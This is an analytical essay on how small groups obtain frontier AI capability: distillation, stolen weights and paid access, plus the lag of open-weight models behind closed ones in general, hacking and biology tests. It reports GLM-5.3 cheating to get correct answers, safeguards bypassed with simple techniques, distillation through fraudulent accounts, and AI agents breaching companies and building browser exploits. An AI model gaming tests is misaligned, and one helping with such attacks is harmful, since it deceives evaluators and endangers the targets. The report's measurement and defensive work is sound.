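A hobbyist can afford distillation. According to *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026), training an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 1.2 million processor-hours from scratch and 622 by distillation. At the $3 an hour used earlier for face models, training from scratch costs about $3.6 million and distillation about $1,900. But the distillation figure excludes the cost of training the teacher model, and 622 hours is so little that the student was probably already a trained model. A small group that distils therefore usually has to download a trained model first.

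Distillation matters to small groups mainly because it can help the companies that release open-weight models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September 2026, Anthropic attributed another 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, ThePrint reported. That month, the NSA, CISA and FBI described distillation as the core of Chinese companies' strategy for developing AI.

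People who train models for a living tend to think this exaggerates its importance. Lambert estimated that the exchanges attributed to Moonshot and MiniMax came to between 150 and 400 billion tokens, enough to improve a model meaningfully. He thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would make a negligible difference. He wrote before the accusation against Alibaba, which would involve about ten times as much text if the exchanges were the same length.

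Lambert also argues that answers copied from Claude, however many there are, cannot replace reinforcement learning, which produces much of a modern model's ability. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks that a program can check, and training strengthens whatever led to success, so the model has to learn from its own attempts. He says in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that copied answers mainly give a model a start in a new subject, and that their share of the final performance is shrinking. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay by a developer at the AI company Zyphra, adds that DeepSeek trained one version of R1 by reinforcement learning alone, without any worked examples. This worked, though the result was less efficient and slightly odd.

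Both sides have an interest in the answer. Anthropic loses business to cheaper copies, while Lambert and Zyphra train their own models partly on other models' outputs. The government advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used for R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 more than six months after the first version of R1, so it could have helped only with later updates. The advisory also says that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on data from Claude Fable 5, but Lambert thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have had an effect.

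Test scores cannot settle the dispute. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a think-tank report that otherwise warns about distillation, acknowledges that a narrowing gap does not show why it narrowed. Training the same model with and without Claude's answers would settle it, but only the accused companies could run that experiment.

Epoch AI's estimate lies in between and seems the most reasonable. It weakly suggests that distillation can cut the computing needed for broadly similar abilities several-fold, but probably not tenfold. In the waiting-time formula, a fivefold saving shortens the 5.4-year wait to about 4.2 years. This helps a company already close to the frontier, but a group with $100,000 would still be years behind.

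### Stealing the weights

A thief who copies a model's weights can use them as if the developer had published them for download, possibly before the developer has released the model or told anyone what it can do. The thief avoids a closed model's filters and monitoring, because those run on the developer's computers.

Stealing a model requires an insider or very good hackers, and running it requires enough hardware, so theft is a more likely route for a government than for a small group. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, write that stopping the most capable attackers would take years of work and measures far beyond those at leading laboratories. They also worry about theft of the software used to build models, since a thief with capable AI agents could keep improving what they stole without hiring a team of researchers.

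A small group can still benefit when somebody else steals or leaks a model. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its language model LLaMA, and within a week people had posted them on several websites. Similarly, if a thief gives away a stolen model, nobody else has to repeat the difficult work of stealing it.

### Paying for a closed model

Paid access is the only ordinary way for a small group to use a frontier model, and it is available as soon as the model goes on sale. The group needs an account, some money and a way to keep the developer from noticing or refusing its requests. The Harvard students used PimEyes in much the same way, paying for access to both the model and the gallery.

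Small groups already misuse general-purpose models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in areas including hacking, fraud, surveillance and biological misuse. In one, Chinese undergraduates used Claude to produce exploits, programs that take advantage of security flaws. CyberScoop summarised the report as showing that AI had removed the skill advantage state-sponsored hackers once had over lone criminals. The report covers only people Anthropic caught, so it cannot show how many others succeeded or how well the safeguards work overall.

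Selling access to a model has a great advantage over releasing its weights, because the developer can correct a mistake. It can ban the undergraduates, block the next attempt and warn their targets. It can also reserve its strongest model for chosen customers, which would close this route to small groups and make distillation harder. Restricting access this way costs revenue, and Lambert expects no leading laboratory to withdraw general paid access soon.

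### Time to proliferate, 2023 and now

Anderljung and colleagues collected five early examples of how quickly AI models spread.

| Original | What followed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN, which generates realistic faces | NVIDIA released it, and fake social media accounts used its faces | Immediate |
| AlphaFold 2 | OpenFold, a free equivalent by outside researchers | About 2 years |
| GPT-3 | Gopher, a better model from DeepMind | About 7 months |
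| LLaMA | Users posted the weights online | About 1 week |
| ChatGPT | Alpaca, an imitation by Stanford researchers | About 3 months |

The times measure different things. Gopher's seven months is a lag between two frontier actors, because Gopher came from one of the world's richest laboratories. DeepMind also kept it private for a year, so counting from the public announcements would have given 19 months. NVIDIA's "immediate" is counted from the release of StyleGAN's code, two months after the paper. For AlphaFold 2, Epoch AI counts seven months instead of two years because it accepts a near-reproduction by a small academic team.

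Alpaca is the most relevant example for small groups. It cost less than $600 because its developers started with Meta's LLaMA and trained it on answers from an OpenAI model. Without Meta's weights, they would have needed a model of their own, which would have been far more expensive. Alpaca was an attempt to recreate ChatGPT and had not been shown to match it, so the three months between the two releases show only how long it took to produce an imitation.

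In 2023, the public got LLaMA through a leak, whereas several companies now deliberately release models close to the frontier. Leading developers now publish less about their methods, and the growth of reinforcement learning has made it harder to copy a whole model from its answers. The risks have also grown. Anderljung and colleagues thought the models of 2023 did not yet seem to pose severe risks to public safety. By 2026, AISI was testing how far models could get through a 32-step attack on a company network without human help.

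### Who decides when small groups catch up

Every route except training from scratch starts with a model that a well-funded developer has already paid to train. A small group needs years to train a model but only an afternoon to download one, so when it gets an unrestricted model depends mostly on when such a developer releases one. Face search was different, because NTechLab could train a competitive model on four servers without waiting for Google or Facebook.

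Developers' release decisions are hard to predict. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published an essay in July 2024 called "Open Source AI is the Path Forward", but by April 2026 the company was reportedly preparing to keep its next model closed and release open versions "eventually". Alibaba has also shown signs of moving towards closed models. Baidu did the opposite and released weights after seeing DeepSeek's success with R1.

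One company achieves little by withholding a model if another company releases a similar one, so small groups get access as soon as any capable developer is willing to release. Lambert argues in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) that a national ban on releases would fail because another country would eventually train and publish a similar model. He notes that training a model near the frontier costs little compared with running one for millions of users, so quite a few governments and companies could afford to train one.

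Developers still need a reason to give their models away. Lambert thinks business economics will decide the supply of open models, and that limits on distillation will not determine how far they trail closed ones. He expected Chinese developers of open-weight models to start running short of money as early as late 2026, and the effects to show in their models three to nine months later. If he is right, strong open models could become scarcer in 2027 without any government restricting them.

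## How many months open-weight models trail closed ones

In 2026 the best open-weight models usually matched the general test scores of closed models that were two to six months older. On hacking tests the lag was four to seven months, and on tests that developers could not study in advance it was eight to ten. Much of the difference between these estimates comes from how researchers choose the test, the dates and the rule for calling two models equal.

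### How to calculate the lag

For language models, the open-weight model's own score sets the level of capability in the lag formula. If a developer publishes the weights on date D and the model scores S on some test, then

lag = D − T(S)

where T(S) is the earliest date on which any closed model scored at least S.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, led the open-weight models in early December 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives its score as 337 on the Progress Index, which the testing company Artificial Analysis built to compare models over several years. Anthropic's closed model Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level on 1 September. Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, a lag of 64 days.

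The lag depends on which dates are compared. Moonshot began selling access to the model on 23 October (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), so paying customers waited only 52 days. The lag also grows until somebody releases a better open-weight model. Nobody had done so by 3 December, when the best downloadable model was 93 days behind.

The formula gives the age of the closed model that open-weight developers have just matched, and cannot predict when they will match today's best closed model. A closed model that they haven't matched yet doesn't count towards the average, however long it has been ahead.

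### General tests

Epoch AI has twice estimated how far open-weight models trail closed ones, using its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. In October 2025 it put the average lag since January 2023 at three months, and in May 2026 at four months.

For the second average, Epoch's researchers took the best open-weight model available on each day of the period and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. To test this, they redrew their benchmark results at random many times and recalculated the scores. They counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of the redraws. This threshold favors open-weight models, and when the researchers instead required a higher score outright, the average lag rose from four months to six.

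The rule matters this much because models released months apart can have similar scores. An earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch's index. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months before, had scored 153.5, and OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had scored 150.0. If Kimi K2.6 had scored two points lower, the simple formula would have matched it with GPT-5 and given a lag of more than eight months. Epoch's range for the Kimi score is 148.4 to 159.3, so an error of two points is quite possible.

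The lag varies a lot between individual releases. The table combines Raschka's figures with those from yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), which used a different index from Artificial Analysis.

| Open-weight model | Weights released | Lag at release | Calculated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 2.3 months | Raschka |
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | 9.8 months | yaroslavvb |
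| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 4.3 months | Raschka |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | April 2026 | 2.2 months | yaroslavvb |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | June 2026 | 3.4 months | yaroslavvb |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | Mid-2026 | 3.1 months | Raschka |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | November 2026 | 2.1 months | Raschka |
| Ergo (Amazon) | December 2026 | 5.7 months | Raschka |

DeepSeek more than halved the lag between open-weight and closed models in under a month when it followed V3 with R1, its first reasoning model. A single release can therefore change the lag more than a year of gradual change. Amazon's Ergo was the best American open-weight model when it came out, but the best Chinese one was about three months ahead. If Chinese companies stopped publishing weights, the lag would immediately roughly double.

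Mozilla also put Chinese open-weight models four months behind the American frontier, Tom's Hardware reports in *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Four months is therefore a fair summary of the gap on public general tests, though open-weight models look best on these tests.

### Public tests and private ones

A developer can tune a model to a public benchmark, or train on its questions by accident. Only the organisation that runs a private benchmark is supposed to have its questions.

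A 2026 analysis measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones on 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private. The analysts set a threshold at roughly every five percentage points on each benchmark, then measured the time between a closed model first crossing it and an open-weight model doing so. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 crossed the same ones on 20 January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. From about 110 such crossings, the analysts calculated a current lag of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones.

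Part of that difference may be an artefact, because two problems make the lag on private benchmarks look longer than it is. People who run these benchmarks often use outside companies to host Chinese open-weight models so that the questions stay secret, and faulty hosting can lower the scores. Developers of closed models have also had access to some of the private questions, as OpenAI did with part of FrontierMath.

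The US government has found a similar pattern with a private test that it wrote and ran on its own servers. In *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, had models rewrite command-line programs in a different programming language. GLM-5.2 passed 41.7% of the hidden checks and GPT-5.5 passed 78.0%. On a well-known public test of fixing software bugs, they scored 75.3% and 81.0%. The contrast was smaller with Anthropic's Opus 4.8, which led GLM-5.2 by 19 points on the private test and 12 on the public one. Secrecy may not explain the whole difference, because the two tests also involve different tasks.

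Z.ai had claimed that GLM-5.2 stood between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, which would have put it no more than two months behind. But CAISI found on its private test that GLM-5.2 was significantly weaker than Opus 4.6, which was already more than four months old.

Old tests also hide the lag, because most models score too high on them for a better one to stand out. GLM-5.2 and nearly every other model scored between 95% and 99% on CAISI's three sets of school competition maths. SemiAnalysis argues that each benchmark is a product of its era and that measuring all models with one set is a mistake. It adds that R1 scored close to the frontier in January 2025 but nobody used it for economically valuable work, whereas the open-weight models of summer 2026 can do many of the coding tasks that companies pay for.

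In September 2026 Epoch AI reported how well models could reason about 60 photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. The best score had risen from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open-weight models were about seven months behind. The lag may be longer here because developers have little reason to tune a model for furniture assembly, but it could also mean that open-weight models are weaker at understanding pictures.

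These studies disagree about whether the lag is shrinking. It has grown since January 2025 according to the 17-benchmark analysis, but shrunk since December 2024 according to yaroslavvb. The different starting points explain some of the disagreement, because the lag was unusually long when V3 came out in December 2024 and unusually short when R1 came out a month later. Epoch's increase from three months to four is too small to settle the question.

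### Hacking tests

A general score is a poor substitute for testing a dangerous capability directly. In July 2026 AISI published its first estimate of the lag in hacking. It found that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones, compared with six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

The shorter figure comes from 70 separate tasks in areas such as finding software flaws, breaking into websites and cryptography. AISI sorted them by the experience a person would need:

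- 18 suit someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security;
- 25 suit an apprentice with one to three years in security;
- 19 suit a practitioner with three to ten years;
- 8 suit an expert with more than ten.

Each model had five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. The pairings did not change when AISI checked them with 96 tasks and 50 million tokens.

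The longer figure comes from The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network of about 20 computers in four sections. AISI estimates that all 32 steps of the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. It matched Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a frontier model even when it was new.

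Small differences in reliability matter a lot in an attack that needs dozens of correct steps in a row. If each step is independent and the model cannot recover from a mistake, a model that completes each step 98% of the time finishes 32 steps in about half its attempts, while one that manages 95% finishes in about a fifth. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or lost track of a long plan. AISI also has fewer networks than tasks, so it treats the seven-month figure as weaker evidence. The networks had no defenders, and attackers faced no penalty for setting off an alarm.

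AISI probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it did not adapt its set-up to them. They were cheaper than the closed models on the separate tasks, as they were on the network. On tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In the other pair, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, so an attacker could make about 44 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus 4.5.

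The number of tokens a model is allowed to use can matter more than the lag. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* rates each model by the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long a human expert needs for them. GPT-5.3 Codex and Opus 4.6 managed tasks of just over three hours, and GLM-5, the predecessor of GLM-5.2, was 5.7 months behind the closed frontier. When the researchers let GPT-5.3 Codex retry its failures with 10 million tokens, its figure rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. At the recent rate of progress, the figure for new models doubles every 5.7 months, so that increase equals ten months of progress. The retries also gave the model a second chance, so the effect of the extra tokens alone is smaller. An attacker could still make up some of the lag by letting a cheap open-weight model run longer.

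CAISI found GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 on hacking, which matches the results from AISI's tasks. Overall, CAISI found GLM-5.2 further behind, level with the six-month-old GPT-5.2. The table shows how much the lag for the same two models depends on the test.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, per yaroslavvb | 3.4 months | 2.2 months |
| AISI's 70 hacking tasks | 4 months | 5 months |
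| CAISI's hacking tests | 4 months | Not stated |
| CAISI's tests of overall ability | 6 months | Not stated |
| AISI's simulated network | Just under 7 months | More than 7 months |

Among leading open-weight models, DeepSeek V4-Pro had the smallest lag in yaroslavvb's records but one of the largest on the network. Someone planning defences around yaroslavvb's figure would have expected a much stronger attacker than existed. The range for GLM-5.2 is narrower, from about three to seven months.

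### What laboratories have not released

All these lags are measured from when the public or a tester gets access to a closed model, which can be well after its developer trained it. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Epoch AI includes only models with enough public results, which it gives as one reason its four-month estimate may be too short.

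Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave it only to selected organisations that defend software (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). Measuring the lag from publicly available models alone therefore leaves out Mythos Preview, even though some defenders were already using it.

A government with early access should count the lag from the day it gets the model. A bank that can only buy public models should count from the public release, so it has less time before open-weight models catch up.

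For an attacker, the lag can even be negative, because someone who cannot get past Claude's filters may get an ability first from an open-weight model, even though a closed model had it months earlier. CAISI switched off the closed models' outer filters when it measured ability, so its scores are for versions that ordinary customers cannot use. In a separate test of safeguards, GLM-5.2 refused none of ten tasks that involved building an exploit. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to bypass the safeguards of its successor, GLM-5.3, between 64% and 100% of the time. These techniques never worked on protected Claude models.

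### The same lag, a wider gap

If progress speeds up, the same lag in months means a larger difference in ability, so the lag alone does not measure how much better the closed models are.

The time-horizon figures make this easy to calculate. Let H be the length of task that the best closed model completes half the time, let d be the time in which H doubles, and let L be the lag. The best open-weight model then manages

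H × 2^(−L/d)

With L and d both at 5.7 months, the open-weight figure is half of H. When closed models reached 3.2 hours, open-weight models would have reached 1.6 hours. A year later, at the same rate, closed models would reach about 13.8 hours and open-weight models about 6.9 hours. The lag would still be 5.7 months, but the gap would have grown from 1.6 hours to about 6.9 hours.

For a given lag, the ratio between closed and open models also grows when progress accelerates. This counts against a possible objection that only the ratio matters and that it has stayed at two to one. Since 2019, H has doubled every 9.8 months, and at that rate a lag of 5.7 months gives closed models 1.5 times the H of open ones. At the faster rate since 2024, the same lag gives them twice the H.

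Kimi K3.1 Pro shows how quickly the gap can change. Willison reported that on the day it went on sale it scored 55 on the Intelligence Index, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 58. Six weeks later it trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Its competitors had released new models in the meantime. Artificial Analysis sometimes changes the tests in this index, so the two gaps may not be exactly comparable.

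A wider gap between open-weight and closed models helps defenders who can use the best closed models, but it doesn't help a victim whose software has a flaw that open-weight models can already find.

### On a home computer

CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on H200, B200 and B300 data-centre processors. A model that fits on a consumer graphics card has to be much smaller, which adds to the lag.

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models small enough to run on a gaming computer trail the best closed models by a year or less. If that still holds, a model running on such a computer should match Mythos Preview's general scores by about April 2027. The lag is probably longer than a year for carrying out a complete attack on a network, because the estimate predates the large hacking gains of 2026 and small models tend to do better on benchmarks than on long or unfamiliar work.

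### The jump of April 2026

In April 2026, AISI recorded some of the largest increases in AI hacking ability it had seen, from Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. It warned in July that its figure for how far open-weight models trail closed ones did not predict how soon open-weight models would match these two.

At first, open-weight models were far behind closed ones at building exploits. CAISI tested this with ExploitBench, which is built on 41 real flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The model gets a version of V8 with the flaw, along with the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. It earns up to 16 flags per flaw, for steps ranging from reproducing a crash to running its own code. Mythos Preview earned 57.2% of the flags and GPT-5.5 earned 40.7%. The open-weight GLM-5.2, released two months after them, earned only 21.4%, even though CAISI's overall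 hacking measure put it just four months behind.

Open-weight models closed much of this gap over the summer. CAISI gave Kimi K3 a score of 32%, about four-fifths of GPT-5.5's. In mid-August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but held back the weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

Anthropic then compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview directly, and *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) gives the results. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%). These rates are lower than CAISI's because Anthropic counted only complete exploits, while CAISI gave credit for partial progress. On 100 tasks that involved taking full control of other open-source programs, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% and Mythos Preview in 6%. Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 had failed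 all of them.

Both differences are small enough to be due to chance, so on this narrow skill an open-weight model roughly matched the April leader in four to five months. Anthropic has a commercial interest in making rival open-weight models look dangerous, but other testers also found GLM-5.3 strong. CAISI judged it the most capable open-weight model at hacking. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) used it to build working attacks on the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

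GLM-5.3 is further behind on a broader index of hacking tests. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed it level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. That means January or February if counted back from GLM-5.3's release in August, which is before the April jump, or March or April if counted back from October, which is around the time of the jump. GLM-5.3 may have caught up at building exploits while remaining weaker at other parts of hacking, as GLM-5.2 was on AISI's network.

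The security company Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 succeeded at multistage attacks but broke instructions in separate tests and cheated to get correct answers (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). Its scores may therefore overstate its ability, since cheating can raise a test score without making a model better at hacking. A criminal may not care how a model gets into a network, but needs it to follow a plan and avoid attracting attention.

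By the end of August, open-weight models had most likely matched much of the April advance in exploit-building, but probably not all of the advance in hacking as a whole. Closed developers kept releasing stronger models in the meantime. By December, the best open-weight model matched a closed model from September on general tests, but those tests cannot show whether it had also caught up with that model at hacking.

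## What cyberattacks and biological weapons require besides a model

The lag in months can be used to work out when a small group will be able to download a model of a given strength, but the group may still lack something else it needs. In 2017, Ton-That could get a free face model but had no gallery to search. For a cyberattack, the other inputs are mostly cheap or public. A biological weapon requires physical materials and equipment, as well as skills that take a long time to learn.

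### What a cyberattacker needs

In hacking, the closest equivalent to a gallery is information about the target: which of its computers are reachable from the internet, what software they run and what flaws that software has. Clearview had to scrape billions of photographs. An attacker needs far less, because a company's web servers must accept connections from strangers so that customers can use them, and AI agents can search for the information. A thief also cares less than a stalker about who the target is, and can try another online shop if the first is too hard to break into.

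The flaws are often public too. Most attacks use known vulnerabilities that companies have not yet patched, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). Patching takes time because security teams often have to test a patch first in case it crashes something, and many fixes require shutting a system down for a while. Attackers were using a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, 20 hours after its disclosure, and one in the program Marimo after 9 hours and 41 minutes, according to a Google report cited by Digital Today, a South Korean news site.

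Attackers often lacked someone who could turn a flaw into a working exploit, the step that Anthropic says scarce expertise held back most. In Anthropic's tests on recent security patches, Mythos Preview built working exploits from 8 of 18 Firefox patches and 8 more from 21 Windows patches, although the Windows source code is not public. Each Windows exploit gave full control of a computer, and the slowest took about 5.7 hours to build, Axios reported. But Anthropic was giving Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so these results were weak evidence of what a small group could do in June 2026.

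### Turning Firefox's fixes into attacks

By October an open-weight model could do similar work. Ament and colleagues at Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3 on Firefox's "patch gap", the time between the publication of a fix and its arrival on users' computers. Mozilla puts security fixes into Firefox's public source code before it ships them. KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026) explains that Mozilla describes them there as ordinary improvements. But anyone who recognises a fix can work backwards to the flaw, which remains in the browsers of about 200 million Firefox users until the next update.

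The researchers gave GLM-5.3 one released version of Firefox at a time, a few simple tools and the information publicly available on the day of that release. They told it to look for fixes that had not yet reached users and gave it no further help. To succeed, the model had to build a web page that read a file from a visitor's computer and sent it to the attacker without the visitor clicking on anything. The same access would let an attacker steal saved passwords or the cookies that keep people logged in to websites.

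GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Its fastest attempt took 12 of the 48 hours allowed, and computing cost about $1,000 per version. A new version came out about once a week, so an attacker with the same success rate could keep a working exploit for the current version all year for about $52,000, and would have at least five days to use each exploit before the next update. No provider's safeguards interfered, including those of the model's developer, Z.ai, though the researchers had described the task as a security exercise.

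The six successes are not independent. Against the most recent versions, the model also needed a second, unpublished flaw, and KIberblick reports that the model found the same one in every attempt. Mozilla fixed this flaw in Firefox 159 on 27 October, after the researchers reported it. The researchers expect the fix to make such attacks substantially harder, and it is not known whether GLM-5.3 could still carry one out.

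The $1,000 figure also excludes a lot of preparation. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on Firefox, including preliminary tests and work on a realistic offline environment. An attacker would not have to repeat all of this work but would probably need some of it. The researchers spent about another $100,000 on Google's Chrome without producing a comparable attack. They don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better prompts or a stronger open-weight model might have succeeded.

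GLM-5.3 could choose among all the fixes awaiting release and needed only one promising place to start. Its six successes out of six therefore do not show that it is better than Mythos Preview, which produced 8 exploits from 18 patches.

### How quickly defenders can respond

Defenders got the closed models first and used the time to find and fix vulnerabilities. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that Opus 4.6 led to fixes for 22 security bugs in Firefox 148, and that an early version of Mythos Preview found 271 vulnerabilities that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150. Organisations in Anthropic's early-access programme found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues.

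Attackers can't use a flaw that Mozilla has fixed against an updated browser. But every fix that Mozilla publishes before shipping it gives attackers a clue to the flaw while browsers are still vulnerable. Antipov (2026) reports in *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии* that Mozilla issued over seven times as many security fixes from February to October 2026 as in the same period of 2025. Mozilla has seen signs that GLM-5.3 can exploit some of the bugs that stronger models found first.

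Mozilla has therefore shortened the gap by releasing updates more often. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, date the change to September, and Antipov describes it as a move to weekly updates. Mozilla also keeps the tests that accompany a fix private until the fix ships, since a test can reveal how the flaw works. It plans to publish fixes for different layers of the browser's defences at different times, so that an attacker who needs a flaw in each layer would get a clue to only one, but it has not said when this will start. The gap cannot be eliminated, because a new version needs a few days of testing and some people delay installing it.

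Updates for other products arrive much more slowly. Ament and colleagues worry most about router software and phone operating systems, whose updates often take weeks or months to reach people. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) suggests that organisations could eventually use AI agents to find and patch flaws in the software they run, instead of waiting for the vendor. This would help a bank with a security team more than a household with an old router.

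### Break-ins by individuals and small crews

Success against a browser in a laboratory doesn't show how often an attack on a real company would work. Nor does success on AISI's simulated networks, which have no defenders or defensive software. Criminals provided some evidence about real attacks in 2026.

The most detailed case is in a Reuters investigation, published in Claims Journal as *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026). Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, searched the internet for copies of Cairn, a free program for running teams of AI agents, that users had accidentally left open to view. He found about two dozen in malicious use. The busiest belonged to a Chinese-speaking hacker who had given the agents fewer than 100 characters of instructions about tactics. From 25 September to mid-October, the agents tried to break into more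 than 1,200 sites, mostly online shops, and succeeded at over 100 companies.

The agents breached about 8% of the sites they attempted. Fagerland estimated the cost at $5,000, or about $4 for each site attempted and $50 for each one breached. A successful break-in typically took about 23 hours. In one, the agents found no flaw in a large company's main application, so they searched public records for its other systems and got in through a control panel. The agents had gathered their own information about the target, the input that took face search companies the most work.

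The victims included the farm equipment maker Deere and the engine manufacturer Cummins, so the agents could get past at least some real defences. But they often got in through peripheral sites. The appliance company SharkNinja said the attack reached a separate site with only product support information, and Cummins was investigating a site run by an outside vendor. Deere had no indication that the hacker had reached sensitive information, and Reuters could not establish how much data the hacker took from any of the companies.

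Other attackers certainly took data. The table combines cases from Claims Journal, Fadilpašić's *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* (2026), and The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026).

| Reported in 2026 | Attacker | AI tools | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | A novice | Claude and Codex | 14 companies breached |
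| August | Russian-speaking extortionists | Cursor | 7 organisations breached |
| September | Not stated | AI agents | 25 companies breached, at least 600,000 card records stolen |
| September | A financially motivated actor | A team of AI agents | Thousands of passwords and other credentials in under six hours |
| October | A Chinese-speaking hacker | DeepSeek and Claude Code | More than 100 companies breached |

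In at least two of these cases, the attackers' carelessness made them easier to study. Fagerland could watch the Chinese-speaking hacker only because the hacker had left Cairn exposed, and Fadilpašić writes that the novice left gaping holes in his own work. More careful attackers are probably missing from the record. It is also unclear how many of the break-ins would have happened without AI agents, since lone hackers were robbing companies long before they had them.

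These cases do not show what open-weight models did on their own, either. The novice used two American companies' services, and the October hacker combined DeepSeek with Claude Code. Barry found that open-weight models trailed in hacking by six or seven months, but criminals did not have to wait that long for break-ins like these, because they could already get enough help from a closed model.

A group willing to attack whichever company is weakest now needs very little besides a model. Attacking a specific, well-defended organisation is harder, because the attacker can't switch to an easier target and staff may notice the first failed attempts. The public cases provide almost no evidence of how often such attacks succeed. Criminals also have to turn access into money, which a model does not do automatically.

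### What models know about biology

A biological weapon requires knowledge, materials, equipment, a place to work and the practical skill to make laboratory procedures succeed. Models mainly supply the knowledge. OpenAI's o3, from early 2025, outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices did biology tasks on a computer. Those with access to models did better than those with only the internet, and sometimes better than experts, despite the models' safeguards.

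Both results come from work done on a computer. In a laboratory, someone can follow written instructions correctly and still fail, because the instructions leave out things that experienced people do without thinking. Novices usually learn these things from a teacher and from their own failures. A model can explain what probably went wrong, but only if the novice notices and describes the right details.

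Scores for open-weight models are less informative about biology than about hacking. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from the lag it found in hacking. If open-weight models trail the frontier in biology by about as much as they do on general tests, they should have matched o3's troubleshooting by early 2026. This extrapolation could be wrong, because a model can do well at mathematics and coding while knowing much less virology, and developers can leave biological data out of training.

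### Novices in a laboratory

The best direct evidence comes from a trial that the research group Active Site ran from June to August 2025. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* calls it the largest and longest in-person randomised trial of AI and biology. The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to complete tasks resembling the work needed to make a virus. About half could use only the internet, while the others could also use the best models of the time from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

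*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that models made no significant difference to the main result, which was how many people completed the full set of core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

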